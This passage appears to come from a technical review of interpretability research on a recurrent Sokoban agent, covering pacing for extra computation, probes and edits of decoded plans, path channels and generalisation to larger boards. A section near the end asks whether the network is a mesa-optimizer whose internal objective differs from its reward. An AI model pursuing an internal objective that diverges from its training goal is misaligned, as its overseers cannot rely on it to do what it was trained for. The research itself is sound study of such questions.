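In some levels the agent walks back and forth before touching a box. In one example it goes down, up, down, up and down, then solves the puzzle without a mistake. When given six thinking steps, it heads straight for the first box and plays the same solution. The walking changed nothing on the board and only gave the agent more passes through the network.

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues searched the 50,000 medium levels for cycles, stretches of play that bring the game back to an earlier state, and found 13,702 after removing duplicates. Most began within the first five moves, when a plan would be least complete. Forcing the agent to compute for six steps before it moved eliminated about 75 per cent of these early cycles.

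In a second test, the experimenters took cycles wherever they occurred and replaced a cycle of, say, four moves with four thinking steps. In 82 per cent of cases the agent did not start another cycle within the next four steps. In at least 60 per cent of levels it then passed through exactly the same states as before for at least thirty steps, which is the median length of a solution on the training levels. This is the best evidence that the agent used the cycles for extra computation rather than for the movement itself. If it had needed to see the board from another square, standing still should have led to different play.

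They also used a probe to measure how accurately the network's activations predicted its later pushes. The probe's score, out of 100, rose by 1.40 points per step while the agent paced in cycles and by 0.84 points per step at the same stage of levels without a cycle. Plans therefore improved faster during pacing, but this does not show that pacing caused the faster improvement. The plan may start out worse on levels that provoke pacing, which would leave it more room to improve.

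The training rewards discouraged pacing. The replication penalised each move by 0.1 points, ten times the penalty that Guez and colleagues used, and also discounted future rewards by a factor of 0.97 per move. Six moves of delay therefore reduce the discounted value of finishing by about 17 per cent (0.97⁶ ≈ 0.83). An agent that paced for six moves on every level would have to solve a fifth more levels to earn the same total from finishing bonuses, but on medium levels, six thinking steps raise the number solved by only about 6 per cent. Pacing can therefore increase the agent's return only if the agent keeps it short or mostly saves it for positions where it makes a large difference. The cycle count, about one for every four levels, is at least consistent with this.

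A policy gradient could teach the agent this habit. Early in training, the agent sometimes steps away and back by chance. If its memory keeps improving the plan during these idle moves, it solves some levels that it would otherwise have spoiled, and the higher return makes the moves more likely when the network is in a similar internal state. On easy levels the same moves only lose points, so the update discourages them. Reward would then have taught the agent to gain time for computation, even though computation isn't part of the scoring. An agent that only executed stored responses would gain nothing from the delay.

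Another possible explanation is that the agent's plan has not settled. The agent may set off one way, change direction as the plan changes, and return to where it began. Because the network keeps computing during these moves, thinking steps would remove these cycles too, even if training never favoured them. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues saw something similar in a level they built with one box and two equally good routes. The agent took three steps to the right, returned, and went left. In a level from the medium training set, it got stuck in a cycle that was clearly a mistake, repeatedly putting one box on a target, removing it, and putting another box on the same target.

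The smaller DRC(1,1) also paces, but thinking steps remove only about 60 per cent of its cycles. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues take this to mean that more of its cycles are accidental, which would fit its weaker play. Another check is to retrain an agent with a no-operation action that carries a smaller penalty than a move. If the agent had been pacing to gain time, it should learn to stand still when it used to pace. An agent that dithers for lack of a plan would also learn to do this, so the test does not cleanly separate the two. A stronger sign of a learned habit would be for the agent to wait only where extra time helps.

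### What could produce the same behaviour

A network that repeatedly applies a simple rule, like the earlier one that extends a single chain of pushes, might also benefit from extra time, avoid tempting pushes and learn to pace, as a planner would. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes a convolutional network that learned to solve 9×9 mazes from labelled examples and was then applied to a 33×33 maze. Filling dead ends means blocking every open square that has only one way out, then blocking any new dead ends this creates, until only the path from start to finish is left. More passes fill longer dead ends, but the method never has to propose a route and check where it leads.

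Extra time could also help a network correct a poor first guess. Suppose a Sokoban network first assigns each box to the nearest target, which gives two boxes the same target, and needs several passes to detect the conflict and reassign one. Acting on the first guess would produce premature pushes that waiting would prevent. Such a network need not compare complete solutions. The simplest version of this account, in which the network just needs time to take in the board, is less plausible. Each layer passes information at least one square, so the nine layers in a single step can already carry it across the 8×8 playable area, and the DRC also has its shortcut for spreading a summary everywhere. A gain that lasts for six steps suggests that the network is doing more than reading its input.

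Extra thinking time causes the DRC to fail 2.23 per cent of medium levels. A search that judged solutions correctly and kept the best one found so far would never fail a level for this reason. The failures fit a process that keeps revising its answer and sometimes makes it worse. They also fit a planner with a faulty evaluator, or one whose memory cannot hold a good plan while it considers others.

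The thinking-time test can also miss planning. The ResNet has no memory to update, so it would fail the test even if it computed a complete plan for every move.

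## How the Sokoban network represents and builds its plans

We cannot tell from behaviour alone whether the DRC plans, because a network that only refines a first guess could pass the same tests. But the DRC's internals are unusually easy to examine, because each layer of its memory has the same layout as the board. If the network stores a route for a box, the obvious place to look for it is in the numbers for the squares along that route.

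### Reading a plan from memory

Bush and colleagues first guessed what such a plan would contain. They gave every square two labels: the direction from which the agent will next enter the square, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off that square. Either label can also be "never". Because the labels depend on what the agent does later, the researchers could only fill them in after an episode ended. They then trained linear probes to predict the labels from the network's memory at earlier moments.

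Their agent was a DRC(3,3) that had trained for 250 million moves. If g is the list of 32 numbers that one layer holds for one square, the probe computes a score for each label k,

l_k = w_k · g,

and answers with the label that scores highest. Five labels with 32 weights each make 160 weights, far too few to work out a route across a board. The probe never sees the neighbouring squares either, so if it succeeds, the network must already have done most of the work.

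A probe might still do well by exploiting regularities in the puzzles, such as boxes tending to move towards nearby targets. Bush and colleagues therefore trained a second set of probes on the raw picture of the board, and these did far worse than the probes trained on the network's memory. Giving the probes a 3×3 patch of squares helped the picture probes considerably but hardly helped the memory probes, which suggests that the network stores what will happen on each square at the matching position in its memory.

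Most squares play no part in a solution, so a probe could be right most of the time by always answering "never". The researchers guarded against this by reporting F1 scores. For a label such as "push right", precision P is the share of the probe's "push right" answers that are correct, and recall R is the share of true "push right" squares that the probe finds. Then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the five labels. If 85 per cent of squares were "never", a probe that always predicted "never" would be 85 per cent accurate, but its macro F1 would be about 0.18.

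Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on the hard Boxoban levels. Their probes read all three layers at once and skipped the first five moves of each episode, when the plan is still forming. The probe for box directions had an F1 of 86.4 out of 100, compared with 72.3 for agent directions. The box probe also predicted at least 90 per cent of box moves fifty steps ahead. Taufeeque and colleagues pooled the answers for all labels into one F1, which gives common labels more weight, so their scores are not directly comparable with those of Bush and colleagues.

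Bush and colleagues also found fewer mistakes in the box routes they decoded than in the agent routes. Most of the errors concerned how the agent would walk between pushes. The researchers suggest that the network mainly plans where the boxes will go and adds the walking as needed. This would make sense in Sokoban, because the agent can undo a walk but often cannot undo a push.

The decoded plans improve while the agent waits. When Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five thinking steps, the plans' macro F1 rose over the fifteen passes through the network. They then built 80 levels of the corridor puzzle for each of four corridor lengths: 2, 6, 10 and 14 squares. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed no thinking steps at the shortest length, two at 10 squares and three at 14.

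The plans decoded by the probes suggest why longer corridors require more thinking steps. In the examples with the longest corridors, the plan at first has the agent push the near box into the corridor's mouth. During the thinking steps, a planned walking route grows backwards from the far box. When the route reaches the mouth, the plan changes to pushing the near box sideways. If the network only needed time to take in the board, a longer corridor on a board of the same size should not require more steps.

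During training, the network's plans also become easier to decode as it benefits more from extra thinking time. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the network every million moves for the first 50 million. For each copy, they measured how well probes could decode its plans and how many more of 1,000 medium levels it solved when given five thinking steps. The two measures were strongly correlated, and the benefit became reliable only once the plans were fairly easy to decode. But a network acquires many abilities early in training, so these two could have improved together without one depending on the other.

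### Changing the plan

A probe can read information that the network never uses. To find out whether the decoded plans guide behaviour, Bush and colleagues wrote new ones into the memory. They took the weights that a probe had learned for a label and added them to the numbers at a square:

g′ = g + w_k.

The researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it could push a box to a target by a short or a long route. Each set consisted of 25 designs, each in eight rotations and reflections. Without edits, the agent took the short route. The researchers marked the squares of the short route as "never" and the start of the long route with the direction that led into it. An edit counted as successful only if the agent then solved the whole level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the edits with random vectors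 of similar size.

| Layer edited | Agent routes, probe vectors | Agent routes, random vectors | Box routes, probe vectors | Box routes, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors did surprisingly well on agent routes, but their success varied widely between vectors, with a standard deviation of 38 percentage points in the third layer. Some evidently diverted the agent quite often, perhaps because almost any strong disturbance along the short path can deter it. The third-layer results for box routes are therefore easier to interpret, because random edits almost never produced the long route there, while the probe's vectors produced it four times out of five.

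Bush and colleagues also tested 200 corridor puzzles that the agent always failed when given no thinking steps. They edited the memory to indicate that the agent would step into the corridor, without specifying what should happen to the near box. When they made this edit in the second layer, the agent usually pushed the near box out of the way and solved the puzzle, so the network had adjusted one part of the plan to fit another. Editing only the box's direction worked no better than a random edit in the second layer, but in the third layer it worked much better than editing only the agent's direction. Bush and colleagues infer that the network detects conflicts between planned routes in the second layer or between the second and third.

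All these levels were handmade, with a clear choice between two options. Taufeeque and colleagues used the hard levels instead and tried to change single moves. Where h is the list of activations and p the probe's weights for the desired direction, their edit was

h′ = h + (p / ‖p‖²) · max(0, α − p · h).

Each edit was the smallest change that raised the probe's score for one direction to a chosen level α. The researchers also set the scores for the other directions to zero. An edit counted as successful if the agent's action changed to match that direction.

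At any moment, there are three directions other than the one the agent was going to choose. The average causal effect is the success rate of edits over all three, and for box directions it was 49.3 per cent. The best-case effect counts a moment as a success if at least one of the three edits worked without getting the box stuck in an obvious way, and it was 82.5 per cent. For example, if the agent is about to push a box up, and the edits for left and right work but the edit for down fails, the moment scores two thirds on the average measure and one on the best-case measure.

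Taufeeque and colleagues introduced the second measure because the network seemed to resist pushes that would make the puzzle unsolvable, such as pushing a box against a wall when the rest of the plan needed the box to come away from that wall. Such resistance is plausible and would suggest that the network checks planned moves. But three independent attempts that each worked 49.3 per cent of the time would produce at least one success in 87 per cent of cases, so the rise to 82.5 per cent is no evidence of such resistance. The researchers also edited only one square at a time, so the rest of the memory still held the old plan, which may have overridden the edit.

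Edits to agent directions had a best-case effect of only 20.7 per cent, although Bush and colleagues had steered the agent's walking almost perfectly. The two results would be consistent if the network uses its walking plan only when the agent is not pushing a box. The levels made to test agent routes began with a long walk, whereas the hard levels mixed walking and pushing. Taufeeque and colleagues give this explanation in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* for a similar gap in their later results.

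### Path channels

The later paper examined the same network and found the plans in a simpler form that can be read without a trained probe. Each of the three layers stores 32 numbers in memory for every square. Each of the 32, taken across all squares, forms a map of the board called a channel, which gives 96 channels in total. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected them all and found that many stand for a direction. In a channel for pushes to the right, a high value at a square means that if a box is there, the agent will push it right.

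The researchers count 59 of the 96 channels as path channels. Twenty of these describe box movements, ten describe the agent's movements, and 29 combine several directions. The other 37 include channels that mark targets and other objects, channels that pick out the next move, and 21 whose role they could not work out.

Short-term path channels hold moves due within about ten steps, and long-term path channels hold moves about ten to fifty steps away. This lets the network plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions at different times. Suppose the first box must move right across the square and the second must later move down across it. The short-term channel for "right" is active at that square and suppresses the short-term channel for "down", while the long-term channel for "down" stores the second push. Once the first box has passed, the suppression ends and the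 stored push moves into the short-term channel for "down".

To test the importance of these channels, the researchers erased the information the channels carried over from earlier computation, but let the network recompute their values from the current board. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the number of medium levels solved by 57.6 per cent, and erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5 per cent. To compare groups of equal size, they also erased a random 37 of the path channels, which reduced the number solved by 41.3 per cent. Long-term plans therefore depend mostly, but not entirely, on the path channels.

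Directly editing the box channels changed the agent's action in 86.3 per cent of cases, compared with 82.5 per cent using a probe in the earlier paper. Both figures use the lenient measure, in which any one of the alternative directions will do. Taufeeque and colleagues think the probes did slightly worse because they also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. Editing the channels that pick out the next move gave almost complete control, at 99.7 per cent, but this only shows how a finished plan becomes an action.

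### How a route grows

The channels show the plan at a given moment. To see how the network builds it, Taufeeque and colleagues looked at the weights that connect the channels. These weights form kernels, small grids that determine how much each square's new value depends on the old values at that square and its neighbours. The network applies the same kernel at every square.

Consider a single row of squares, numbered from left to right, and let r(x) be the value at square x in a channel for pushes to the right. Leaving out the memory's gates and most of the other channels, one pass does roughly this:

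r_new(x) = a·r(x − 1) + b·r(x + 1) + e(x) − c·d(x).

The weights a, b and c are positive. The term with a extends a route forwards, from a square to the one on its right, and the term with b extends it backwards. The value e(x) comes from the picture of the board, and is positive next to boxes and targets and negative at walls. The last term subtracts d(x), the value of the competing channel for pushes down.

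Suppose a box is on square 1 and its target is on square 5. The box needs four pushes to the right, from squares 1, 2, 3 and 4. The picture of the board activates the channel at square 1, where the box is, and at square 4, where the last push starts. In the next pass, the forward term activates square 2 and the backward term activates square 3, which completes the route. Extending the route from the box alone would have taken three passes.

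Other kernels turn corners in a route by passing activation from the channel for one direction to the channel for another. These kernels are weaker than the ones for straight lines, so a route tends to go straight until something stops it. Routes grow much more slowly than information can travel. On a 20×20 board, routes had extended seven to ten squares from the box and the target after four moves' worth of computation. This helps to explain why thinking steps are useful even though a single move's computation can carry a signal across the whole board.

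Without a stopping mechanism, the example route would continue into square 5 and beyond. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the picture of the board and channels that mark targets contribute negative values that cancel this extension. Walls have the same effect, so the network does not normally plan to push a box through one.

These negative values also let the network erase a route using the same weights that build routes. If square 3 in the example were a wall, e(3) would be negative. The term with b would carry part of that negative value back to square 2, then to square 1, and the planned pushes would fade.

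The researchers traced this process on a 20×20 level. A route growing backwards from the target reached a junction where it could go straight up or turn left. Because the straight kernels are stronger, it went up, turned at a wall, and ran into a second wall. Negative values then spread back along the failed stretch and weakened the upward route at the junction. The left turn, already represented more weakly, then became the stronger route and led to the box. When the researchers forced the values at the second wall to be positive, the network kept the failed route and planned to push the box straight through the wall.

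They repeated this edit in 512 levels, at moments when part of a plan had abruptly faded next to a negative value. Making the negative value positive prevented the fading in 85.1 per cent of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9 per cent in the short-term ones. The lower figure is not very surprising, because planned pushes in the short-term channels also fade when a competing direction wins.

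In the final part of the process, the short-term channels for different directions compete at each square. Each channel reinforces itself and suppresses the others, so a small lead grows until only one direction remains. In a level with two equally good routes, down then right or right then down, both are visible in the channels at first, but within two moves the slightly stronger one has suppressed the other completely. When the researchers removed the weights connecting the two channels, both routes stayed active.

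The competition between directions develops very early in training. The connections reached their final pattern after 19 million moves, less than one per cent of the total, and then mostly grew stronger. By about that stage, the DRC that Guez and colleagues trained could solve most new standard levels.

These findings come from one trained network and might not hold for others, so Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more from different random starting weights and labelled their channels automatically. They counted a channel if its values almost perfectly separated squares with a given future move from squares without it. They found 28 to 36 such channels in each new network, compared with 38 in the original. All four new networks had the kernels that extend routes in both directions, and most showed the expected pattern of competition. In the original network, the automatic labels agreed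 only moderately with the manual ones (F1 of 73.7 per cent), so the replication supports the general design better than the details.

### Is this search?

Bush and colleagues describe the process as parallel bidirectional search, in which routes grow from both boxes and targets, and several grow in the same pass. They also saw the network revise its plans. In one level, the decoded plan sent two boxes to the leftmost target, which was the only one that one of them could reach. After three passes, the plan sent the other box to a different target. They take such changes as signs that the network evaluates its plans, which their definition of planning requires. But this evidence consists of selected examples, mostly from levels they designed to make plans easy to see, and the network could revise a plan without evaluating it.

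In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues tentatively concluded that their DRC does not compare plans by their predicted outcomes, a comparison that search requires. They saw the network replace one plan with another, but found no sign that it held two plans at once and no mechanism for comparing them.

The researchers also looked for the value of each plan. A probe that read a whole layer explained 97.7 to 99.7 per cent of the variation in the network's estimate of future return. But averaging each channel over the board worked nearly as well, so the probe was probably just counting the squares in the plan. Since every move lowers the score, that count almost determines the return. Probes that read one square at a time did much worse, and the researchers could not use them to find separate values for competing routes.

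The path-channel results fill one of the two gaps. In the level with two equally good routes, the network represents both before one suppresses the other, and at the junction in the 20×20 level, it represents the left turn as a weaker alternative. The network thus holds partial plans side by side and selects between them. In their later paper, Taufeeque and colleagues therefore say that the network implements the bidirectional search that Bush and colleagues had observed.

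The other gap is harder to close because it depends on whether a route's strength counts as a prediction of how well the route will turn out. Strength carries some relevant information, since routes lose strength when they run into walls and gain it when they connect a box to a target. But strength also depends on how straight a route is and which way it goes. In the level with two equally good routes, the network chose "down" over "right" because the channels for "down" reinforce themselves more strongly, which is unrelated to how well either route would turn out.

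The comparison is also local. Directions compete at a square, and the winner spreads along the route. Nobody has found a place where the network compares complete solutions for all four boxes. Yet Sokoban is difficult because the boxes interact. A route that works for one box can make the puzzle unsolvable for the rest, as the push into the corridor does. The experiments on corridor puzzles suggest that the network detects at least some of these conflicts, but the reverse-engineered mechanism does not explain how. Taufeeque and colleagues say they do not know how the network decides when to switch from one box to another. They also found that moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing an obstacle's shape, sometimes changed the plan for no apparent reason.

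It is therefore reasonable to call the process a search for routes, because the network represents alternatives, rejects those that hit obstacles, and tries others. The evidence that it searches over whole solutions is much weaker. The 2024 description still holds for routes, even though the same group has since stopped using it.

### The claim to have found a mesa-optimizer

Taufeeque and colleagues go further and say that the DRC settles whether agentic mesa-optimizers exist. Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires both internal search and an explicitly represented objective. Finding routes plausibly counts as search, but it is less clear that the DRC explicitly represents an objective.

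Their candidate for the objective is the strength of the path channels, which they compare to a Q-function. A Q-function gives the return an agent can expect from taking a given action in a given state. The channels resemble a Q-function because positive values spread along routes from targets, negative values spread along routes from obstacles, and the network selects the direction with the higher value.

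A Q-function for this game should give lower values to longer routes, since each move carries a penalty of a tenth of a point, but the path channels do not seem to encode this penalty. The network usually picks the shorter of two routes because routes grow at a limited speed, so the shorter one tends to connect the box to the target first and suppress the other.

To test this, the researchers wrote most of two routes to the same target into a network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, leaving each two squares short of completion. The network completed both and chose the longer one, whose straight final stretch gave it a higher activation. When they left three squares unfinished on the longer route and two on the shorter, it chose the shorter one. The choice depended on how much of each route remained to be planned and how strongly it was activated on completion, not on the total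 number of pushes.

Despite this, the process can still count as search. Breadth-first search, a standard algorithm, explores all routes at the same speed and stops when one reaches the goal. It finds the shortest route without comparing lengths, because the shortest route gets there first. Its objective is only to reach the goal, and it finds short routes because of the order in which it explores. The DRC could be similar, with an objective closer to "connect boxes to targets" than to "earn as much reward as possible".

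Breadth-first search has an explicit goal test, separate from the routes it explores, and a programmer can replace that test without changing the rest of the algorithm. In the DRC, by contrast, the same numbers represent a route and how good it is, and the targets' influence is spread across the kernels that process the board and the channels that mark targets. If an "explicitly represented" objective must be one that could be located and replaced, Taufeeque and colleagues have not shown that the network has one. Under a looser definition, which requires only an internal quantity that ranks alternatives and steers behaviour, the path channels qualify, and the DRC is a very limited mesa-optimizer.

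Hubinger and colleagues were interested in mesa-optimizers largely because their internal objective might differ from the reward. By the looser reading, the two differ here, because the network's route selection ignores the cost of moves, which the training reward includes. The difference hardly shows in ordinary play, where shorter routes usually connect first, and it became clear only from an artificial starting state. Taufeeque and colleagues call the discrepancy benign.

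### How much of the planner is about Sokoban

The kernels also show how specialised this planner is. Its proposal step starts routes at boxes, targets and the agent, and extends them one square at a time in four directions. Each direction has its own set of channels, and the network has no channel for any other kind of action. If a new version of the game let the agent pull boxes or jump over them, the proposal step could not include those moves in a route.

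The transition model is just as specific, consisting of the one-square shifts in the kernels and the negative values at walls and other obstacles. Together these encode, in effect, the rule that a box pushed right moves one square to the right unless something is in the way. The network does not plan by predicting the next state of the whole board. It treats walls as obstacles because the kernels that read the board respond to their colour, so it might not treat a new kind of obstacle in an unfamiliar colour the same way.

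The evaluator favours routes that connect to targets, and it recognises targets in the same way, through kernel responses learned in training. The network has no input for specifying a different goal, such as putting the boxes in the corners. Getting it to do that would require new weights or a board on which the corners look like targets.

Within these limits, the planner is quite general. The kernels work the same way at every square, so they don't depend on a particular arrangement of walls, and a route can bend as often as the corridors require. The network can combine familiar pushes into sequences it never carried out in training, which a set of stored responses could not do. Strengthening the kernels also helps routes grow long enough for some boards much larger than those in training.

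It is less clear whether the network could plan the made-up manoeuvre from earlier, in which a box has to leave its target and return. The signals that stop a route from extending past a target would make it harder to plan the second push in advance. The long-term channels could perhaps store that push, or the network could form a new plan once the box was on the target. The known parts of the mechanism do not settle the question, but they suggest that a sequence with a new layout and length can still be easier for this planner than a short sequence that uses targets in an unfamiliar way.

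### Other networks and another game

Probes can also read plans in several other networks. The box-direction probe for the small DRC(1,1) that Taufeeque and colleagues trained had an F1 of 72.3 per cent on medium levels. Its predictions were worst for distant moves, which matches the network's weaker play on levels that require long plans. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a DRC(1,9), which runs a single layer nine times per move, and in a DRC(9,1), which runs each of its nine layers once. A network can therefore form plans without repeating the same computation within a move.

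The ResNet is more informative because it has no memory. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe on all its layers together and got an F1 of 84.5 per cent for box directions, close to the score for the DRC. Probes on single layers reached at most 63.9 per cent, and the plan improved through the early and middle layers, so different layers probably work out different parts of it. Unlike in a DRC, the plan did not improve from one move to the next, which supports the earlier suggestion that the ResNet plans afresh at every move. However, these scores measure only how well the probes predict, so they do not show that the ResNet acts on the plan. Bush and colleagues also report evidence that a ResNet plans in Sokoban.

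Bush and colleagues also examined a DRC trained on Mini PacMan, a small grid-based version of the arcade game. They report evidence of planning, but describe the probing results as preliminary. It would be useful to know whether this network also builds routes from both ends. Bush and colleagues suspect that the Sokoban DRC learned to do so because boxes and targets provide obvious starting points. A network trained on a game without fixed destinations might learn to plan differently, or not at all.

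These networks are all convolutional, meaning that they apply the same small kernels across the whole board, and both games take place on grids where things move one square at a time. Such a network can represent a route by marking the squares along it. In most environments, the layout of the problem does not match the layout of the network so closely, so Bush and colleagues consider it an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

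## Tests on larger puzzles, altered puzzles and new tasks

The kernels that extend a route work the same way on every square, regardless of the number of boxes or the size of the board. If a trained network relies mainly on these kernels, it should be able to handle more boxes and larger boards than it was trained on. Researchers have tested this in several ways, mostly by changing the size of the puzzle. Tests that isolate a new kind of strategy are much harder to find.

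### More boxes on the same board

Guez and colleagues trained their networks on levels with four boxes and tested them on levels with up to seven, keeping the board the same size. At seven boxes, the DRC(3,3)'s performance had dropped by 3.5 per cent and was still above 90 per cent. The smaller DRC(1,1)'s performance dropped by 18.5 per cent, to below 80 per cent. I2A's developers had reported a 34 per cent drop in the same set-up for their network, which simulates moves with a learned model.

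The path channels may explain why extra boxes reduced the larger network's performance so little. The network stores a planned push at the square where the push will happen, and has no separate slot for each box. Three more boxes add three more routes to the same map, and the kernels can extend all of them in the same pass. But the boxes also block each other more often. The DRC(1,1) has the same board-shaped memory and its performance still fell far more, so the layout of the memory can't fully explain the result. The DRC(1,1) has one layer of computation per move instead of nine, which may have been too little to resolve the conflicts between boxes.

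Seven-box levels count as a new size here because the agent still has to order its pushes so that none blocks a later one, as it did with four boxes. Some seven-box levels may also have needed manoeuvres that were rare or absent in training, but a single success rate can't show whether they did.

### Walls that appear and vanish

Bush and colleagues examined the plans their network formed in several kinds of altered level. Some levels had extra boxes and targets, and some had no agent on the board. In others, a wall appeared partway through and blocked the obvious route for a box, or a wall vanished and opened a better one. For each kind, they give examples in which the network formed a suitable plan. The researchers built these levels by hand to make plans easy to see, so the examples show that the network can plan under such conditions, but not how often it does.

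Walls in Boxoban never move, so a vanishing wall is outside the network's training distribution, but it may be easier to handle than it seems. The network recomputes the negative values at walls in every pass, so once the wall is gone, the kernels can extend a route through the gap. The network also had plenty of practice in training with boxes, which are moving obstacles.

The rules of pushing stayed the same in all these levels, so the network's transition model was still correct. Changing what a push does, for instance by making boxes slide until they hit something, would be a harder test. The kernels encode a shift of one square per push, so the network would presumably plan the wrong route from the first push, even if it represented the new board correctly.

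The levels without an agent can't be solved, so only the network's plan can be judged. The network still plans routes for the boxes, which fits Bush and colleagues' suggestion that it plans mainly for the boxes and adds the agent's movements as needed.

### Fitting the network to a larger board

A trained DRC cannot run on a larger board without modification. Its core could process one, but the final network, which outputs the move probabilities, accepts only a fixed number of inputs. It takes 32 numbers for each of the 100 squares, 3,200 in all, and connects each of them to 256 units. These connections use 819,200 weights, well over half of the DRC's total. A 20×20 board would produce 12,800 numbers, and the final network has no weights for the additional 9,600.

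In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues solved this problem by replacing the final network with probes. The last layer of the core already represents the next move, and a probe for each direction can read it at any square. To get one decision from the whole board, they gave each direction a score:

score = 1.21 · mean − 0.06 · maximum + 0.21 · positive share + bias.

The mean and maximum cover the probe's outputs at all squares, and the positive share is the proportion of squares where the output is above zero. Each direction has its own bias. None of these quantities depends on the number of squares, so the formula works on a board of any size. The researchers fitted it on 3,000 ordinary Boxoban levels to reproduce the original network's choices as closely as possible, using no larger boards and no further reinforcement learning. The whole replacement has 135 parameters.

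The copy predicted the next move correctly only 77.9 per cent of the time on medium levels. If every wrong prediction ruined the level, the agent would complete a thirty-move solution about once in 1,800 attempts (0.779³⁰ ≈ 0.00056). Many of the errors must be harmless, such as walking around a box the other way. Others surely cause failures, so when the modified agent fails on a large board, the cause may be the replacement rather than the plan.

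### Results on larger boards

The researchers tested the modified network on published collections of Sokoban levels, with a limit of 1,000 moves instead of 120. The network solved 221 of the 486 levels no larger than the training boards (45 per cent), 38 of the 203 with one side longer than ten squares (19 per cent), and 64 of the 484 with both sides longer than ten squares (13 per cent).

The original network solves 99 per cent of standard Boxoban levels, so success had already fallen by more than half before the boards got any bigger. Part of this drop is due to the new output layer, and part to the levels, which range from puzzles made for children to ones the researchers themselves found challenging. The table gives results without thinking steps for some of the collections.

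| Collection | Levels | Solved | Levels larger than 10×10 | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban Jr. 1 | 60 | 85.0% | 19 | 73.7% |
| Simple Sokoban | 61 | 55.7% | 51 | 47.1% |
| Sokoban Jr. 2 | 54 | 48.1% | 40 | 45.0% |
| Microban | 155 | 31.0% | 17 | 5.9% |
| Howard's 1st set | 100 | 4.0% | 54 | 0% |
| XSokoban | 40 | 2.5% | 39 | 2.6% |
| Sokoban | 50 | 0% | 48 | 0% |

The network solved 56 of the 110 larger levels in the first three collections, which were easy levels, but only 3 of about 370 in all the other collections. Its overall success rate on larger levels was 13 per cent.

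Size itself does seem to matter. In the same three collections, the network solved about 85 per cent of the smaller levels, compared with 51 per cent of the larger ones. This comparison is also imperfect, because a designer with more space may use more difficult ideas. Still, the network solved levels as large as 18×21 and 14×27, nearly four times the area of any board it was trained on.

On most collections, two to four thinking steps brought some benefit and further steps brought no more. However, the network solved one XSokoban level only when it had 128 thinking steps. It solved another level with 0 to 16 steps but failed with 32 or more.

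### The zig-zag limit

The agent could fail one of these levels because the route is long, the idea is unfamiliar or the output layer is imperfect. To test length more directly, Taufeeque and colleagues built a zig-zag level in which the agent takes boxes from the left side of the board to targets on the right through a series of vertical lanes. The route is straightforward but long, and the researchers could make the level as large as they liked by adding and lengthening lanes.

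The network solved every zig-zag up to 15×15, which has five lanes. It failed at 16×16 and above, no matter how many thinking steps it had. In these larger levels, it pushed boxes through some lanes but could not find the rest of the way.

Beyond a certain zig-zag length, giving the DRC more time did not help. An explicit search algorithm such as A* keeps an exact record of the positions it has reached, so it would still find the route through a longer zig-zag, given enough time and memory.

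In their later paper, Taufeeque and colleagues traced the limit to the path channels. On a large board, the values that mark a planned route get weaker as the route gets longer. In a 40×40 level, the network could not extend a plan beyond about 10 to 15 squares.

A simplified calculation illustrates why extra time does not fix this. Suppose each square on a route receives a fraction a of the value at the square before it. After k squares, a starting value of 1 has become

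r(k) = aᵏ.

If a is 0.8 and the network ignores values below 0.1, the route stops growing ten squares from its starting point, because 0.8¹⁰ is about 0.107 and 0.8¹¹ is about 0.086. Further passes only repeat the same values. This might rarely matter on a board with a playable area of 8×8, where routes grow from both ends, but on a large board it would prevent the network from completing long routes.

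### Strengthening the kernels

The researchers therefore strengthened the kernels by multiplying the weights that update and maintain the network's memory by 1.2, without retraining. The network could then solve zig-zags up to 25×25. They also enlarged the previous section's level, where a route runs into a wall and the network has to back up to a junction. The original network solved this level at 20×20 but failed at 30×30 and 40×40. With the stronger weights, it solved versions up to 40×40, sixteen times the area of a training board.

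In the simplified calculation, multiplying a by 1.2 raises it from 0.8 to 0.96, and the route extends 56 squares before its value fades below 0.1. The real network's routes also faded on much larger levels. Multiplying a by 1.4 raises it to 1.12, so the value grows with every square until something else in the network limits it. A mistaken route can then persist as easily as a correct one.

Something similar happened in the real network with a factor of 1.4. Its plan for the 40×40 level got stuck in a loop, the network could not back out and try another path, and the values on other squares changed chaotically from step to step. The paper is inconsistent about this factor. According to the main text, the network solved a 40×40 level with a factor of 1.4, but according to the appendix that describes the experiment in detail, it succeeded with 1.2, and 1.4 is the example of what goes wrong.

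The single number a is a considerable simplification. The researchers also tried scaling all the network's weights and scaling only the kernels of the path channels, but neither worked as well. How far a plan reaches evidently depends on more than the path channels, but not equally on every part of the network.

### What the edits reveal about the planner

Replacing the output layer did not change the core, so the core ran on an 18×21 board with weights learned on 10×10 boards. The original policy would have failed all of these levels because it could not accept them as input. The planning routine therefore worked on larger boards than the original policy could accept, and a purely behavioural test of that policy could not have detected this.

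With its trained weights, the network could not extend a plan through a 16×16 zig-zag, and the alternative output layer had not helped. Multiplying weights by 1.2 made only a very small change to the routine. It strengthened existing operations without adding new ones or any examples of long routes. Training had evidently produced a procedure that could work at this scale, but with weights tuned to the distances on a small board.

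Training plausibly stopped there because the rewards depended only on routes that fit inside the training levels. Once the kernels were strong enough for those routes, strengthening them further would not have increased the reward, and might have reduced it by making wrong routes harder to abandon.

The researchers deserve part of the credit for the 40×40 result, because they had worked out what the channels represent, noticed the values fading and chosen which weights to scale. An agent with frozen weights cannot do this for itself. A more natural experiment would be to continue training the network on slightly larger boards. If it learned to handle them much faster than an untrained network, that would be good evidence that it needs only a small adjustment. The experiment would also show whether training with ordinary rewards can produce the adjustment that the researchers made by hand.

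### Large mazes and mazes with loops

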